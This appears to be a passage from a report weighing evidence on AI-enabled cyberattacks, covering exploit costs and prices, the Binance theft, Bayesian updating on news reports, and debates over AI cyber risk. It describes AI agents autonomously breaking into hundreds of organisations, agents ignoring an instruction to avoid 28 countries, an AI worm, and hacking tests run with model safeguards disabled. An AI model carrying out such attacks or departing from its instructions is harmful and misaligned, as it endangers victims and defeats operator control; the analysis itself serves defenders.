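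Still, some cases suggest that investigators miss a lot. Check Point misjudged VoidLink until it found the developer's exposed files. IT Brew reports that Unit 42 could read the instructions behind the campaign against 400 targets because the agent accidentally started a file server that exposed them. Both discoveries depended on a mistake. Even an AI developer can overlook a break-in by its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, which the company found by reviewing its test records.

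There is also evidence for the other explanation. Most of the files that Unit 42 collected were crude or were demonstrations, and Cisco Talos saw similar weaknesses in the tools that unskilled attackers made with AI. Until mid-2025, AI probably sped up writing malware more than it raised attackers' success. It is much less clear whether that still holds, because the models have improved so much since then and attackers got results in Google's 2026 findings. Undercounting is almost certainly happening too, but nobody knows whether investigators miss a tenth of successful AI attacks or nine tenths.

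#### What data would help

Researchers could measure the bias directly with a blind test. They could give analysts tools whose history only the researchers know, made with and without AI by both skilled and unskilled people, and ask which ones involved AI. Security testing companies could supply the tools. If analysts recognised AI about equally often in skilled and unskilled work, the undercounting explanation would be much weaker. If they recognised it eight times as often in the unskilled work, we could correct existing counts with the formula above.

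Investigators could also take a random sample of successful break-ins and check records of the attackers' activity for AI use, whether or not the malware shows any sign of it. These records could come from criminals' servers, which police sometimes seize, and from the logs AI companies keep of customers they ban. The logs cover only models that the companies run themselves, so an attacker using an open-weight model on a private computer would still not be counted.

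Other measures don't require anyone to recognise which attacks used AI. If AI only helps attackers write malware faster, the number of malware files should rise sharply while the number of successful break-ins stays about the same. If AI also helps attackers succeed, break-ins should rise too, and attacks should start sooner after a software fix comes out, even if few of them show signs of AI.

One such measure has already changed. TechRadar's *AI is helping hackers make new malware faster and more complex* reports Unit 42's finding that attackers can now take a victim's data in 72 minutes, compared with around five hours before AI. That is about four times faster, and the speed-only explanation does not easily account for such a change in real attacks. But Unit 42 infers AI's role from the timing, and better ordinary tools or more practice could also save attackers hours.

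The easiest check would be to add a comparison group. Palo Alto could take 405 pieces of malware with no known link to AI, from the same sources and months, and search for them in the same records. If about 3% of those had also reached customers, the 3% figure for AI-linked malware would reflect the contents of malware collections rather than any effect of AI.

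## What do these reports say about the cost of attacking?

XBOW spent about $40,000 on AI while building its Chrome exploit chain, and Google paid $250,000 for it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, was offering up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit in 2024. None of these figures measures the cost of using XBOW's chain to break into someone's computer.

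The cost of making an exploit includes salaries, computers and AI, for failed attempts as well as successful ones. The price is what a buyer pays for the finished exploit, which can be far more than it cost to make. The cost of a successful attack also includes reaching the victims, and it depends on how often the exploit works. Companies like XBOW and Calif mostly provide evidence about the cost of making an exploit. That evidence is incomplete, since XBOW's $40,000 figure leaves out its researchers' pay and the months of preparation.

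### What buyers pay for

Software makers pay bounties so that they can fix a flaw. Brokers buy exploits from the people who find them and sell them on, often to governments that want the flaw to stay unfixed. The best-known public figures are these:

| Buyer | Item | Amount | Paid or only offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Full exploit chain for Chrome | $250,000 | Paid |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | Chrome exploit | Up to $3 million | Offered |
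| Crowdfense, 2024 | WhatsApp or iMessage exploit | $3–5 million | Offered |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | iPhone exploit | $5–7 million | Offered |
| Operation Zero, Russia | iPhone or Android exploit chain | Up to $20 million | Offered |
| Advance Security Solutions, United Arab Emirates | Tool that hacks a phone by text message | Up to $20 million | Offered |
| Operation Zero | Eight stolen zero-day exploits | $1.3 million in total | Paid |

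Most of these are the highest prices buyers advertised, and a broker gets publicity from a $20 million offer even if nobody collects it. Recorded Future's *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web*, which mentions both $20 million offers, cautions that actual payments and terms are opaque. Roberts and colleagues at the Atlantic Council call brokers and resellers essential to the trade. Resale makes the market even harder to follow, because the same exploit may be sold several times at prices nobody publishes.

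The eight stolen exploits are a rare case where the public learned what a broker had paid. Peter Williams, who ran the division of the US defence contractor L3Harris that deals in spyware and zero-days, pleaded guilty in the case, according to The Record. He received $1.3 million in cryptocurrency for the eight, as Lee reports in *US Treasury sanctions Russian 'exploit broker'…uncovers $1.3 million in crypto transactions*. That is about $160,000 each, or less than 1% of the advertised $20 million. This sale doesn't show that real prices are generally 1% of advertised ones, because the eight may have been for easier targets than an up-to-date phone, a thief is in a poor position to bargain, and L3Harris presumably still had copies, so the broker wasn't buying exclusive knowledge of the exploits.

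Pesoli and colleagues argue that the cost of making an exploit limits the supply of exploits but doesn't set the price by itself. The price also depends on how useful the exploit is to the buyer, how scarce it is, whether the buyer has exclusive access, what legal risks it carries, and whether there is a cheaper way to get the same result.

Exploit prices can rise or fall with scarcity. 9to5Mac (2019) reported that the broker Zerodium cut its price for one kind of iPhone exploit from $1.5 million to $1 million in 2019 because so many researchers were offering them. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero raised its top offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million, citing "high demand on the market". The cost of making an exploit can't have risen a hundredfold at the same time.

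Exclusivity matters because an exploit loses most of its value once the software maker hears of it. This is partly why a broker may pay more than a bounty programme. Software makers also have a reason to keep bounties down. Katie Moussouris, then at the bounty company HackerOne, told Fortune (2015) that if rewards of around $1 million became common, companies would struggle to keep their developers and testers, who might quit to hunt for bugs.

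Selling to these brokers carries legal risk. The US Treasury has sanctioned both brokers behind the $20 million offers, which generally bars Americans from doing business with them (MeriTalk lists the people and firms involved). SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* notes that Williams went to jail. Anyone who sells to such a broker will want a lot of money for taking that risk, which raises the exploit's price but not the cost of making it.

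#### Have prices fallen because of AI?

The top price brokers pay for phone exploits rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019, and is now between $7 million and $9 million, according to Vlcek's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*. If AI had made these exploits plentiful, we might expect prices to have fallen. Vlcek argues that a public model gives all its users the same bugs, which are worth little, while bugs that only one party can find become more valuable.

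This is plausible, but Vlcek's company, AISLE, sells bug-finding and gains if customers believe good bugs are still hard to find. Crowdfense was already offering up to $7 million in 2024, so most of the rise came before the models that Calif and XBOW used. Apple and Google spent those years making their phones harder to break into, which would raise prices with or without AI. We can conclude only that AI had not visibly flooded the market for the best phone exploits by late 2026.

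### From the cost of a tool to the cost of a break-in

An attacker can use the same tool many times, so the cost of developing it has to be spread over all the break-ins it leads to:

cost per success = (D + n × o) / (n × s)

Here D is the cost of developing the tool, n is the number of attempts before it stops working, o is the cost of each attempt, and s is the success rate. The fraction divides the attacker's total spending by the expected number of successes.

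In a hypothetical example, each attempt costs $2,000, which pays for researching the victim, writing a convincing message and renting servers. Five per cent of attempts succeed. AI cuts the cost of developing the tool from $250,000 to $25,000.

| Attempts before the tool stops working | Cost per success when D is $250,000 | Cost per success when D is $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $90,000 | $45,000 |
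| 10 | $540,000 | $90,000 |

An attacker who gets 100 attempts used to spend $450,000 for five successes and now spends $225,000. An attacker who gets only 10 attempts used to spend $270,000 for an average of half a success and now spends $45,000. Both save $225,000, which halves the first attacker's cost per success and divides the second's by six.

Cheaper development helps attackers most when they can use a tool only a few times. Spies often face this limit, because each use gives investigators another chance to find the exploit. Recorded Future says the spyware Predator is so expensive to license that its operators are likely to save it for high-value targets such as politicians and business leaders. If competition led spyware makers to pass a large drop in development costs on to customers, less prominent people would become worth spying on.

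The formula also shows a limit on how much AI can save attackers by making exploits cheaper. Even if the tool were free, each success would still cost $2,000 / 5%, or $40,000. For the attacker who makes 100 attempts, doubling the success rate to 10% would save as much as cutting development costs by 90%.

These savings assume that nothing else changes, but AI may well change the number of attempts, n. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) uses "half-day" for an exploit that is technically a zero-day but targets software that AI models search constantly. Somebody else may find the same flaw at any time, so the buyer must expect the exploit to stop working sooner. If AI cut the development cost in the example to $25,000 but also cut the number of attempts from 100 to 10, the cost per success would be $90,000, the same as before AI.

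A hastily made tool might also work less often. If the success rate fell from 5% to 2.5%, the attacker with 100 attempts would be back at $90,000.

XBOW's and Calif's reports help us estimate D. They contain very little about the other three numbers, because neither company attacked anyone.

### Which costs AI has lowered

The evidence on cost is strongest for finding flaws. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most striking bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so Pesoli and colleagues divide the total cost by the "several dozen" findings. If there were between 24 and 48 findings, each cost at most about $400 to $800, not including the cost of paying an expert to check it.

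The cost is also dropping quickly. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test in which several public models looked for the same critical flaw in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. An early attempt took 25 hours and $350 and didn't find it. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and by September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells AI bug-finding and chose a flaw that it knew was there. An attacker doesn't know which part of a program is worth searching, and would have to pay for many searches that find nothing. The flaw would also be only one part of a full exploit chain. But Xint's choice of flaw doesn't explain why the same test became about ten times cheaper in two months.

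Writing exploits has become cheaper too, but the figures are hard to compare, and the two below don't measure the cost of breaking into an up-to-date phone. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two exploits for Firefox for about $4,000 in AI use, or $2,000 each, and they worked only with security features removed. *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, relays Anthropic's figures for an exploit chain for an already known Linux flaw, which cost under $2,000 and took about a day.

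There is less evidence on the cost of each attempt, but one campaign suggests that it can fall a lot. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) relays an investigation of this campaign by the security firm GreyNoise. On 31 August 2026, a single operator directed a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software that schools and offices use. The agents built a test lab, wrote exploits for two bugs that had been public for four days, and broke into a first real victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted successful break-ins at 395 victims in 48 countries, and half of the victims were schools.

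The model was cheap and open-weight. Ezra and Zhang wrote for the newsletter of a venture capital firm, which stands to gain from dramatic stories about technology, but they took the numbers from GreyNoise. In the formula, this attacker had a low D, a tiny o and a very large n. If the exploits cost $2,000 and the operator made 1,000 attempts at $5 each, with 5% succeeding, each break-in would cost $140. The real costs are unknown, but they could be several times higher and still be trivial.

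If attacks are getting cheaper, there should be more of them. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that the number of exploitations Google counted almost doubled. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Falling costs could explain the rise, but attackers also have more published flaws to choose from, and investigators may be getting better at noticing attacks.

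### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. The theft shows how much else an attack can require, even if exploits cost nothing.

The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) and Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, relay Binance's own account:

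- In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets clicked a malicious search ad and downloaded a tampered version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
- In September, somebody posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a real job-hunting site. A fake HR representative shared a social media account with personal photos to build trust. Near the end of a second interview, the engineer received an "assignment" and ran it on a work computer. It contained malware.
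- On 20 October, the hackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two more engineers, including the one from June.
- On 29 October, they used one engineer's computer and another's stolen credentials to start the theft. They emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency in four minutes, and were still moving money nearly four hours after they began.

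Binance called the program in the fake assignment "zero-day malware", apparently because the engineer's security software didn't recognise it. The company doesn't describe an exploit for an unknown flaw, and the hackers may not have needed one, since the engineer ran the program for them. The hackers spent most of their effort choosing people, gaining their trust and learning how Binance moves its money, so an AI that wrote Chrome exploits for free would have saved them very little.

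Nobody has settled how much AI mattered in the theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said afterward that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) claimed in its headline that AI had made this hack easier, but Zhao was talking about hacking in general. He also has some reason to blame a technology that many people worry about rather than his company's controls.

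Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents directly carried out the attack, but thinks its speed suggests that the hackers used AI to improve their methods. The speed is weak evidence of AI use because an ordinary script can empty a wallet in minutes, and part of the operation took months.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new part of the attack was the hackers' use of Binance's AI tool. Segal said of the other steps that "none of it required a model". This seems right, but AI can still make a step cheaper even when it isn't required. The hackers could have used a chatbot to write the recruiter's messages or invent the fake company, and Binance's account of the attack wouldn't necessarily show this. Cybore sells a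 product that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial reason to focus on the interview.

#### Attackers take the cheapest route

Pesoli and colleagues stress that attackers can switch methods. A group that wants a developer's access can buy stolen passwords, bribe an employee or set up a fake company, and any of these may be cheaper and more reliable than a zero-day. They cite two large surveys of break-ins. In Verizon's 2025 report, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, with stolen credentials in 22% and by phishing in 16%. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, puts exploitation at 33%, credentials at 16% and phishing at 14%. The two firms investigate different victims, but both found that exploits are one of several common ways in. Cheaper exploits will therefore change attackers' behaviour mainly where they become cheaper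 than the alternatives.

The amount attackers can steal matters too. Binance said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026, and about $2.85 billion of the stolen money was frozen. If the thieves kept the remaining $3.45 billion, they could have spent almost $60 million on each of 58 attempts, counting the theft and the 57 that were stopped, and still broken even. This is a rough calculation, because the 57 may have come from several groups and probably varied a lot in size, but it suggests that saving a few hundred thousand dollars on an exploit would hardly affect whether somebody attacks Binance.

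The saving matters much more when the victim is smaller. In the invented example with 100 attempts, a criminal who could extract $60,000 from a company would lose money when each success cost $90,000, but would make money at $45,000.

### Do experts or novices gain more?

AI can lower the cost of attacking by making experts faster or by letting novices do things they could not do before. Suppose 1,000 experts each build one exploit a year, and AI lets each of them build ten. That adds 9,000 exploits a year, the same number as if AI let 9,000 novices build one each. But the experts' exploits would probably work against harder targets, and the experts would be better at staying unnoticed and turning access into money. The novices would be harder to track, and some would attack people for reasons that experienced criminals would not consider worth the effort.

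XBOW and Calif provide evidence about experts, while the security company Forescout provides some about novices. In its 2026 tests, half of the AI models developed exploits on their own, whereas 93% of those it tried a year earlier had failed. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, succeeded without complex instructions. Forescout reasonably infers that inexperienced attackers can now use them, but its own researchers ran the models, not novices. The models also found a flaw that Forescout's analysts had missed when they examined the same software by hand, so AI can help experts find flaws they would otherwise miss, as well as work faster.

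The operator who attacked the print-management software might be a better example of a novice, since the agents did the technical work. But GreyNoise's findings, as Ezra and Zhang relay them, don't show how skilled the operator was, and coordinating a few hundred agents takes more than a beginner's skill. The agents also ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries, which an experienced criminal might give to stay out of trouble with particular governments.

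Novices could already buy attack tools before AI could write them. Anyone with the money can buy a kit like ZeroDayRAT, so for common tools AI mostly offers a cheaper or more flexible alternative. AI makes a bigger difference for tools that novices couldn't find at a price they could afford, such as exploits for bugs disclosed only days earlier.

The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* predicts that much of the important research will soon consist of pointing an agent at a program's source code and typing "find me zero days". If so, the difference between experts and novices would shrink a lot. It probably already has for known bugs in ordinary business software, but the public successes against up-to-date phones and browsers in 2026 still came from experts or AI companies.

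### Do defenders save as much?

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. A software maker has its own source code, knows how the product is supposed to work, and doesn't need a reliable exploit, because evidence of a flaw is enough to justify a fix. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox. Mythos Preview had identified 271 bugs for one version of the browser alone.

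In the formula, faster fixing reduces n, so it can raise the cost of attacking even while AI makes tools cheaper to develop, as with d'Antoine's half-days. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), a senior Google executive, expects that code will eventually be harder to exploit than ever, because developers will build AI models that find vulnerabilities into their work. But deSouza warns of a "critical window of risk" before that happens.

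Defenders have to do work that attackers can skip. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a software maker has to examine every plausible report. When Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox earlier in 2026, Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22 turned out to be vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, assuming each report takes an expert between half an hour and two hours at $100 to $250 an hour. Somebody then has to write each fix, make sure it breaks nothing else, and release it. Mozilla has paid staff for this, but many open-source projects rely on volunteers who do it in the evenings, and they get more reports because of AI but have no more time to handle them.

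A fix protects people only once they install it, and Google has seen attackers turn fixes into exploits without human input. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to do this. An office that installed updates every 14 days was safe from these exploits. If attackers now need one day, the office can be exposed for up to 13 days after each fix, even though it updates as often as before.

Installing updates immediately would help, but some attacks begin before an update is available. Pesoli and colleagues report that, according to the security firm VulnCheck, attackers used about 29% of the vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in 2025 on or before the day they were officially published. In October 2026, two critical bugs in PHP, a language that runs most websites, leaked before the fix was ready. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit them 12 hours before anyone could install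 the fix, according to Ezra and Zhang.

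## How much should one report change an estimate of AI cyber risk?

Suppose a company announces that five of its researchers, working with AI, built a tool for breaking into phones in ten days. A reader who already thought this was fairly likely should now be more confident, but how much more depends on how likely the company was to make the announcement if it were false. If the company would have made it either way, the reader has learned almost nothing. The reader has learned a lot if a false announcement would have been very hard to make, for example because Apple's engineers had to confirm the result first.

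### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, turns this idea into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 40% has odds of 40 to 60, or about 0.67. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 become 3/4, or 75%.

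For example, a reader might start with a 40% probability that a team of fewer than ten people can build a particular tool in two weeks.

- **A bare press claim.** Companies gain from such announcements and outsiders can rarely check them, so suppose the announcement is 90% likely if the claim is true and 75% likely if it is false. The ratio is 90/75, or 1.2. The new odds are 0.8, which is a probability of 44%.
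- **A claim backed by the software maker's fix.** Suppose this is five times as likely if the claim is true. The new odds are 3.3, or 77%.
- **An independent reproduction with full logs.** With a ratio of 20, the new odds are 13.3, or 93%.

Only one of these ratios applies to a given report. The two stronger kinds of evidence already include the company's announcement, so multiplying all three ratios would count it three times.

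The answer also depends on where the reader starts:

| Starting probability | Press claim (1.2) | Fix (5) | Reproduction with logs (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 36% | 69% |
| 40% | 44% | 77% | 93% |
| 80% | 83% | 95% | 99% |

The ratios are judgements, and nobody has measured them. The one for the fix is probably the most debatable, because a fix confirms the flaw but not the two weeks or the size of the team. Someone who thinks that companies with real flaws often misstate the timing might use a ratio of 2, which gives 57%, while someone who thinks they are mostly honest about it might use 10, which gives 87%. These conclusions are very different, but the two people can see that they disagree about how honest such companies are about timing.

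Missing evidence should also change the estimate. If a software maker would normally have released a fix by now but hasn't, the ratio is below 1. A ratio of 0.5 would lower the reader's estimate from 40% to 25%.

### Five articles about one experiment

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere published a paper about a worm that uses an AI model to choose its attacks. This is the university prototype that Scientific American covered. The worm spread to roughly three fifths of a simulated company network of 33 machines in a week. At least five outlets wrote about it:

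- Goldman's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026), in Fortune
- Gizmodo's *‘A Fundamentally New Threat’*
- eWeek's *Researchers Build ‘AI Worm’ That Chooses Its Own Attack Path*
- Mogensen's article in Scientific American
- Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026)

All five articles report the same experiment, so if it was flawed, they are all wrong. Once the first article is out, the next four are likely to follow whether or not the claim is true, so each adds a ratio close to 1. Someone who instead gave all five a ratio of 1.2 would multiply the odds by about 2.5, raising a 40% belief to 62%. Counting the ratio of 1.2 only once would raise it to 44%.

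A later article that adds new information can be more useful than five that only retell the paper. Live Science asked outside experts about the worm, and one of them, Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University, pointed out that many of the machines were deliberately vulnerable and that none had active defences. This should lower a reader's estimate of what the worm could do on a real network.

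The claim that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks spread in the same way. It appeared in the paper by Siegel and colleagues, in Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) and in Sivesind's article. All three relied on the same tables, but a reader in 2025 might reasonably have thought that a university, its research centre and the trade press all agreed. When the paper was taken down, the newsletter and the article lost their supporting evidence. Readers can avoid this mistake by tracing each article to the original work and counting experiments instead of articles.

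### Failures that nobody publishes

Readers hear about successes far more often than failures, which distorts some conclusions much more than others.

Suppose we want to know whether AI lets half of all expert teams break into a certain browser within a month, or only one team in 20. If we pick one team in advance and it succeeds, that is strong evidence for the first view, because success was 50% likely on that view and 5% likely on the second. Since success was 10 times as likely on the first view, a 40% belief in it should rise to 87%. Now suppose 20 teams try, and we hear only from those that succeed. The announcement might look identical, but it is much weaker evidence, because at least one success is almost certain on the first view and still 64% likely on the second. Hearing of a success is then only about 1.6 times as likely on the first view, so the same 40% belief should rise to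 just 51%.

One real success is enough to show that malware can be built with AI, even if 19 other teams failed.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* similarly calls one-off reports of AI finding vulnerabilities hard to reproduce and limited as evidence that models are improving. Irregular has an interest in this argument because it builds a competing kind of evidence, a set of tests with fixed goals on real systems. But the argument is right, because nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts failed.

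The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does report failures. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with fairly strong security. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it had no weak path built in for the models to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. From these results, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably above 78%. A report of one success that left out the number of attempts would have been compatible with almost any rate.

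GPT-5.6 Sol is also the model that XBOW used against Chrome. Its failure on the other task is a good reason not to assume that a model can do alone what it did while working with Brendan Dolan-Gavitt. The failure doesn't cast doubt on XBOW's result, because the two tasks are very different.

### Old evidence counted twice

The starting probability should already include everything the reader knew before the report came out, which by late 2026 was a lot. In January 2024, *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. In 2025 the NCSC made a similar forecast for the period up to 2027. Both forecasts used phrases that the NCSC ties to set ranges of probability.

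AISI estimates how fast models are improving at hacking by tracking the length of the tasks they can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. At the first rate, it would grow almost threefold in a year, and at the second almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded even the faster trend.

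A reader who had followed these developments already had some reason to expect something like XBOW's Chrome chain by the autumn. A likelihood ratio of 5 would raise a starting estimate of 80% by 15 percentage points and one of 40% by 37. It would be a mistake to start at 80% because of the trend and then raise the estimate again because XBOW's supporters cite the same trend.

Some readers make the opposite mistake and never change their minds, because they dismiss each report as weak or unsurprising. Each dismissal may be fair, but ten independent reports with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 each would together multiply the odds by about 58, enough to raise a 40% belief to 97%. An old estimate can also be out of date. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC now says that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

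### Four beliefs that move by different amounts

"AI cyber risk" covers several beliefs, and a report can be excellent evidence for one and nearly useless for another. The table applies this distinction to XBOW's report. The ratios are illustrative, and each belief starts at 40% only for easy comparison.

| Belief | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists: experts with AI can build a full Chrome chain in about a week | 20 | 93% |
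| It is cheap | 3 | 67% |
| Novices have it | 1.2 | 44% |
| Harm from hacking will rise | 1.3 | 46% |

#### The capability exists

This belief changes most because one confirmed success is almost enough to settle it. Google checked XBOW's chain and paid for it, so the main remaining doubt is whether "about a week" is accurate, given the months of preparation.

#### It is cheap

The ratio in the table is modest because XBOW's $40,000 covers only its AI use over six days. The Zero Energy test is better evidence. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of AI. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. These figures include the whole search for a way in, and no expert had to guide the runs.

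These figures don't measure the cost per success against real victims. Nobody was monitoring the simulated network, and an attacker whom defenders throw out halfway has to pay for another attempt. KBY Technologies adds that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to the internal network than AISI had intended, although the models had no passwords. But even if these problems made the test understate the cost tenfold, a break-in would cost less than $2,000.

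#### Novices have it

Successes by experts barely change the estimate of what novices can do with AI. The Toronto worm is an example. Its makers used a small open-weight model, which Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, told Live Science challenged the assumption that only the most advanced models are risky. But building such a worm still takes technical expertise, according to U of T Engineering's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*. A novice would need more than a downloadable model, because the researchers also had to build the software around it.

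Zero Energy should change this belief more, because the models broke in without human help. A novice with the same models might do almost as well as an expert. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a novice using the public versions would have to get past those first.

Open-weight models are a way around this problem. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that they trail the best closed models by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten. They are much cheaper to run, and users can easily bypass their safeguards. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so if the gap holds, open-weight models will match it between March and June 2027. The NCSC expects comparable open models to arrive during 2027. But AISI has warned that the gap it measured doesn't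 predict whether open models will repeat the biggest recent jumps. Novices probably don't have this capability yet, but may well have it within a year.

#### Harm will rise

A new capability causes more harm only if attackers prefer it to their current methods, defenders fail to stop it, and victims lose something. XBOW's report provides no evidence about any of these conditions. It slightly reduced the danger, because Google fixed the bugs.

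The Zero Energy result is also inconclusive. AISI says it doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage in a live network. The NCSC thinks it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. It thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, but this only helps companies that monitor their networks.

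Official forecasts point towards more harm. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to leave attackers' goals mostly unchanged but considers it highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to work at larger scale. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports a more specific forecast that AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to play a part in a ransomware attack on essential services, such as power or water, by 2028. A single attack would make that forecast true, even if total losses fell that year.

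Counts of past incidents can't settle how much one report should change an estimate of AI cyber risk. The NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026. A year earlier, *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review* (2025) noted a 50% rise in "highly significant" incidents. The two figures cover different categories, so they don't form a trend, and neither shows how many of the attackers used AI.

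### Early warning, confirmation or distraction?

#### Early warning

Government agencies mostly treat these reports as early warnings. In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published a joint call to action, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the agencies warned that advanced models were likely to increase the risk to businesses and governments "over the coming months". After the Zero Energy test, Peter Haigh wrote in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

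They argue mainly that a capability one laboratory or company has today will soon be available to others, while defenders may need years to replace old systems. A guest commentary on Claude Mythos for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that restricting one model could not contain the capability, because OpenAI and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group were already working on similar systems. Nicolas Papernot, one of the worm's creators, also suspects that the time left to build defences is quickly running out.

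The Zero Energy result supports this view, partly because it surprised AISI, which ran the test. Before April 2026, no public model had finished AISI's earlier and much easier network. AISI then spent five months building a hard one, and two models solved it the first time it was used. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected it to last "a lot longer". If AISI underestimated the models, other people probably did too.

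Haigh's post adds the judgement of the NCSC, an agency that sees real attacks every day. It is not a second piece of evidence for the test result, because the NCSC reviewed the network's design and the post is about the same runs.

#### Confirmation

Others think that these reports mostly confirm what specialists already knew. Hutchins called the statement that the Toronto worm could target almost any device "technically correct and emotionally misleading", because any connected device with vulnerable software has been open to this kind of attack for decades. Cheek (2026), in *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*, wrote that the worm "isn’t a breakthrough. It’s a confirmation." Cheek works for Flare, a security company, and security companies benefit when readers believe that the threat has already arrived.

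People who call a report a "warning" and people who call it "confirmation" may disagree less than they seem to, because they started with different estimates. Suppose a specialist was already 90% sure that small teams could build such tools, and a company director thought it 20% likely. A report with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise the specialist's estimate to 98% and the director's to 56%. The director is right to be alarmed by a report that the specialist can truthfully call old news.

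Hutchins' point is also weaker than it first appears. Attackers could always exploit vulnerable devices in principle, but somebody had to choose the flaw and write the attack for each kind of device. If a worm can do this by itself, an old weakness becomes more dangerous even if the device hasn't changed. Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology makes this argument and says the attacker's cost for each additional victim falls to almost zero. That is an overstatement for a worm that took a week to spread through part of an undefended network, but the cost probably does fall.

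#### Distraction

The researcher Kevin Beaumont, who helped discredit the 80% figure, argued in 2025 that talk of AI ransomware distracts from how break-ins really start. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him saying that incident response companies all report "the classics", such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices at the edge of a network.

The NCSC's figures for the following year still fit this. Most successful attacks used familiar methods, and 88% of incidents at large organisations began through a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a remote-access service. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, says in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* that far too many significant incidents happen "because the fundamentals are not in place".

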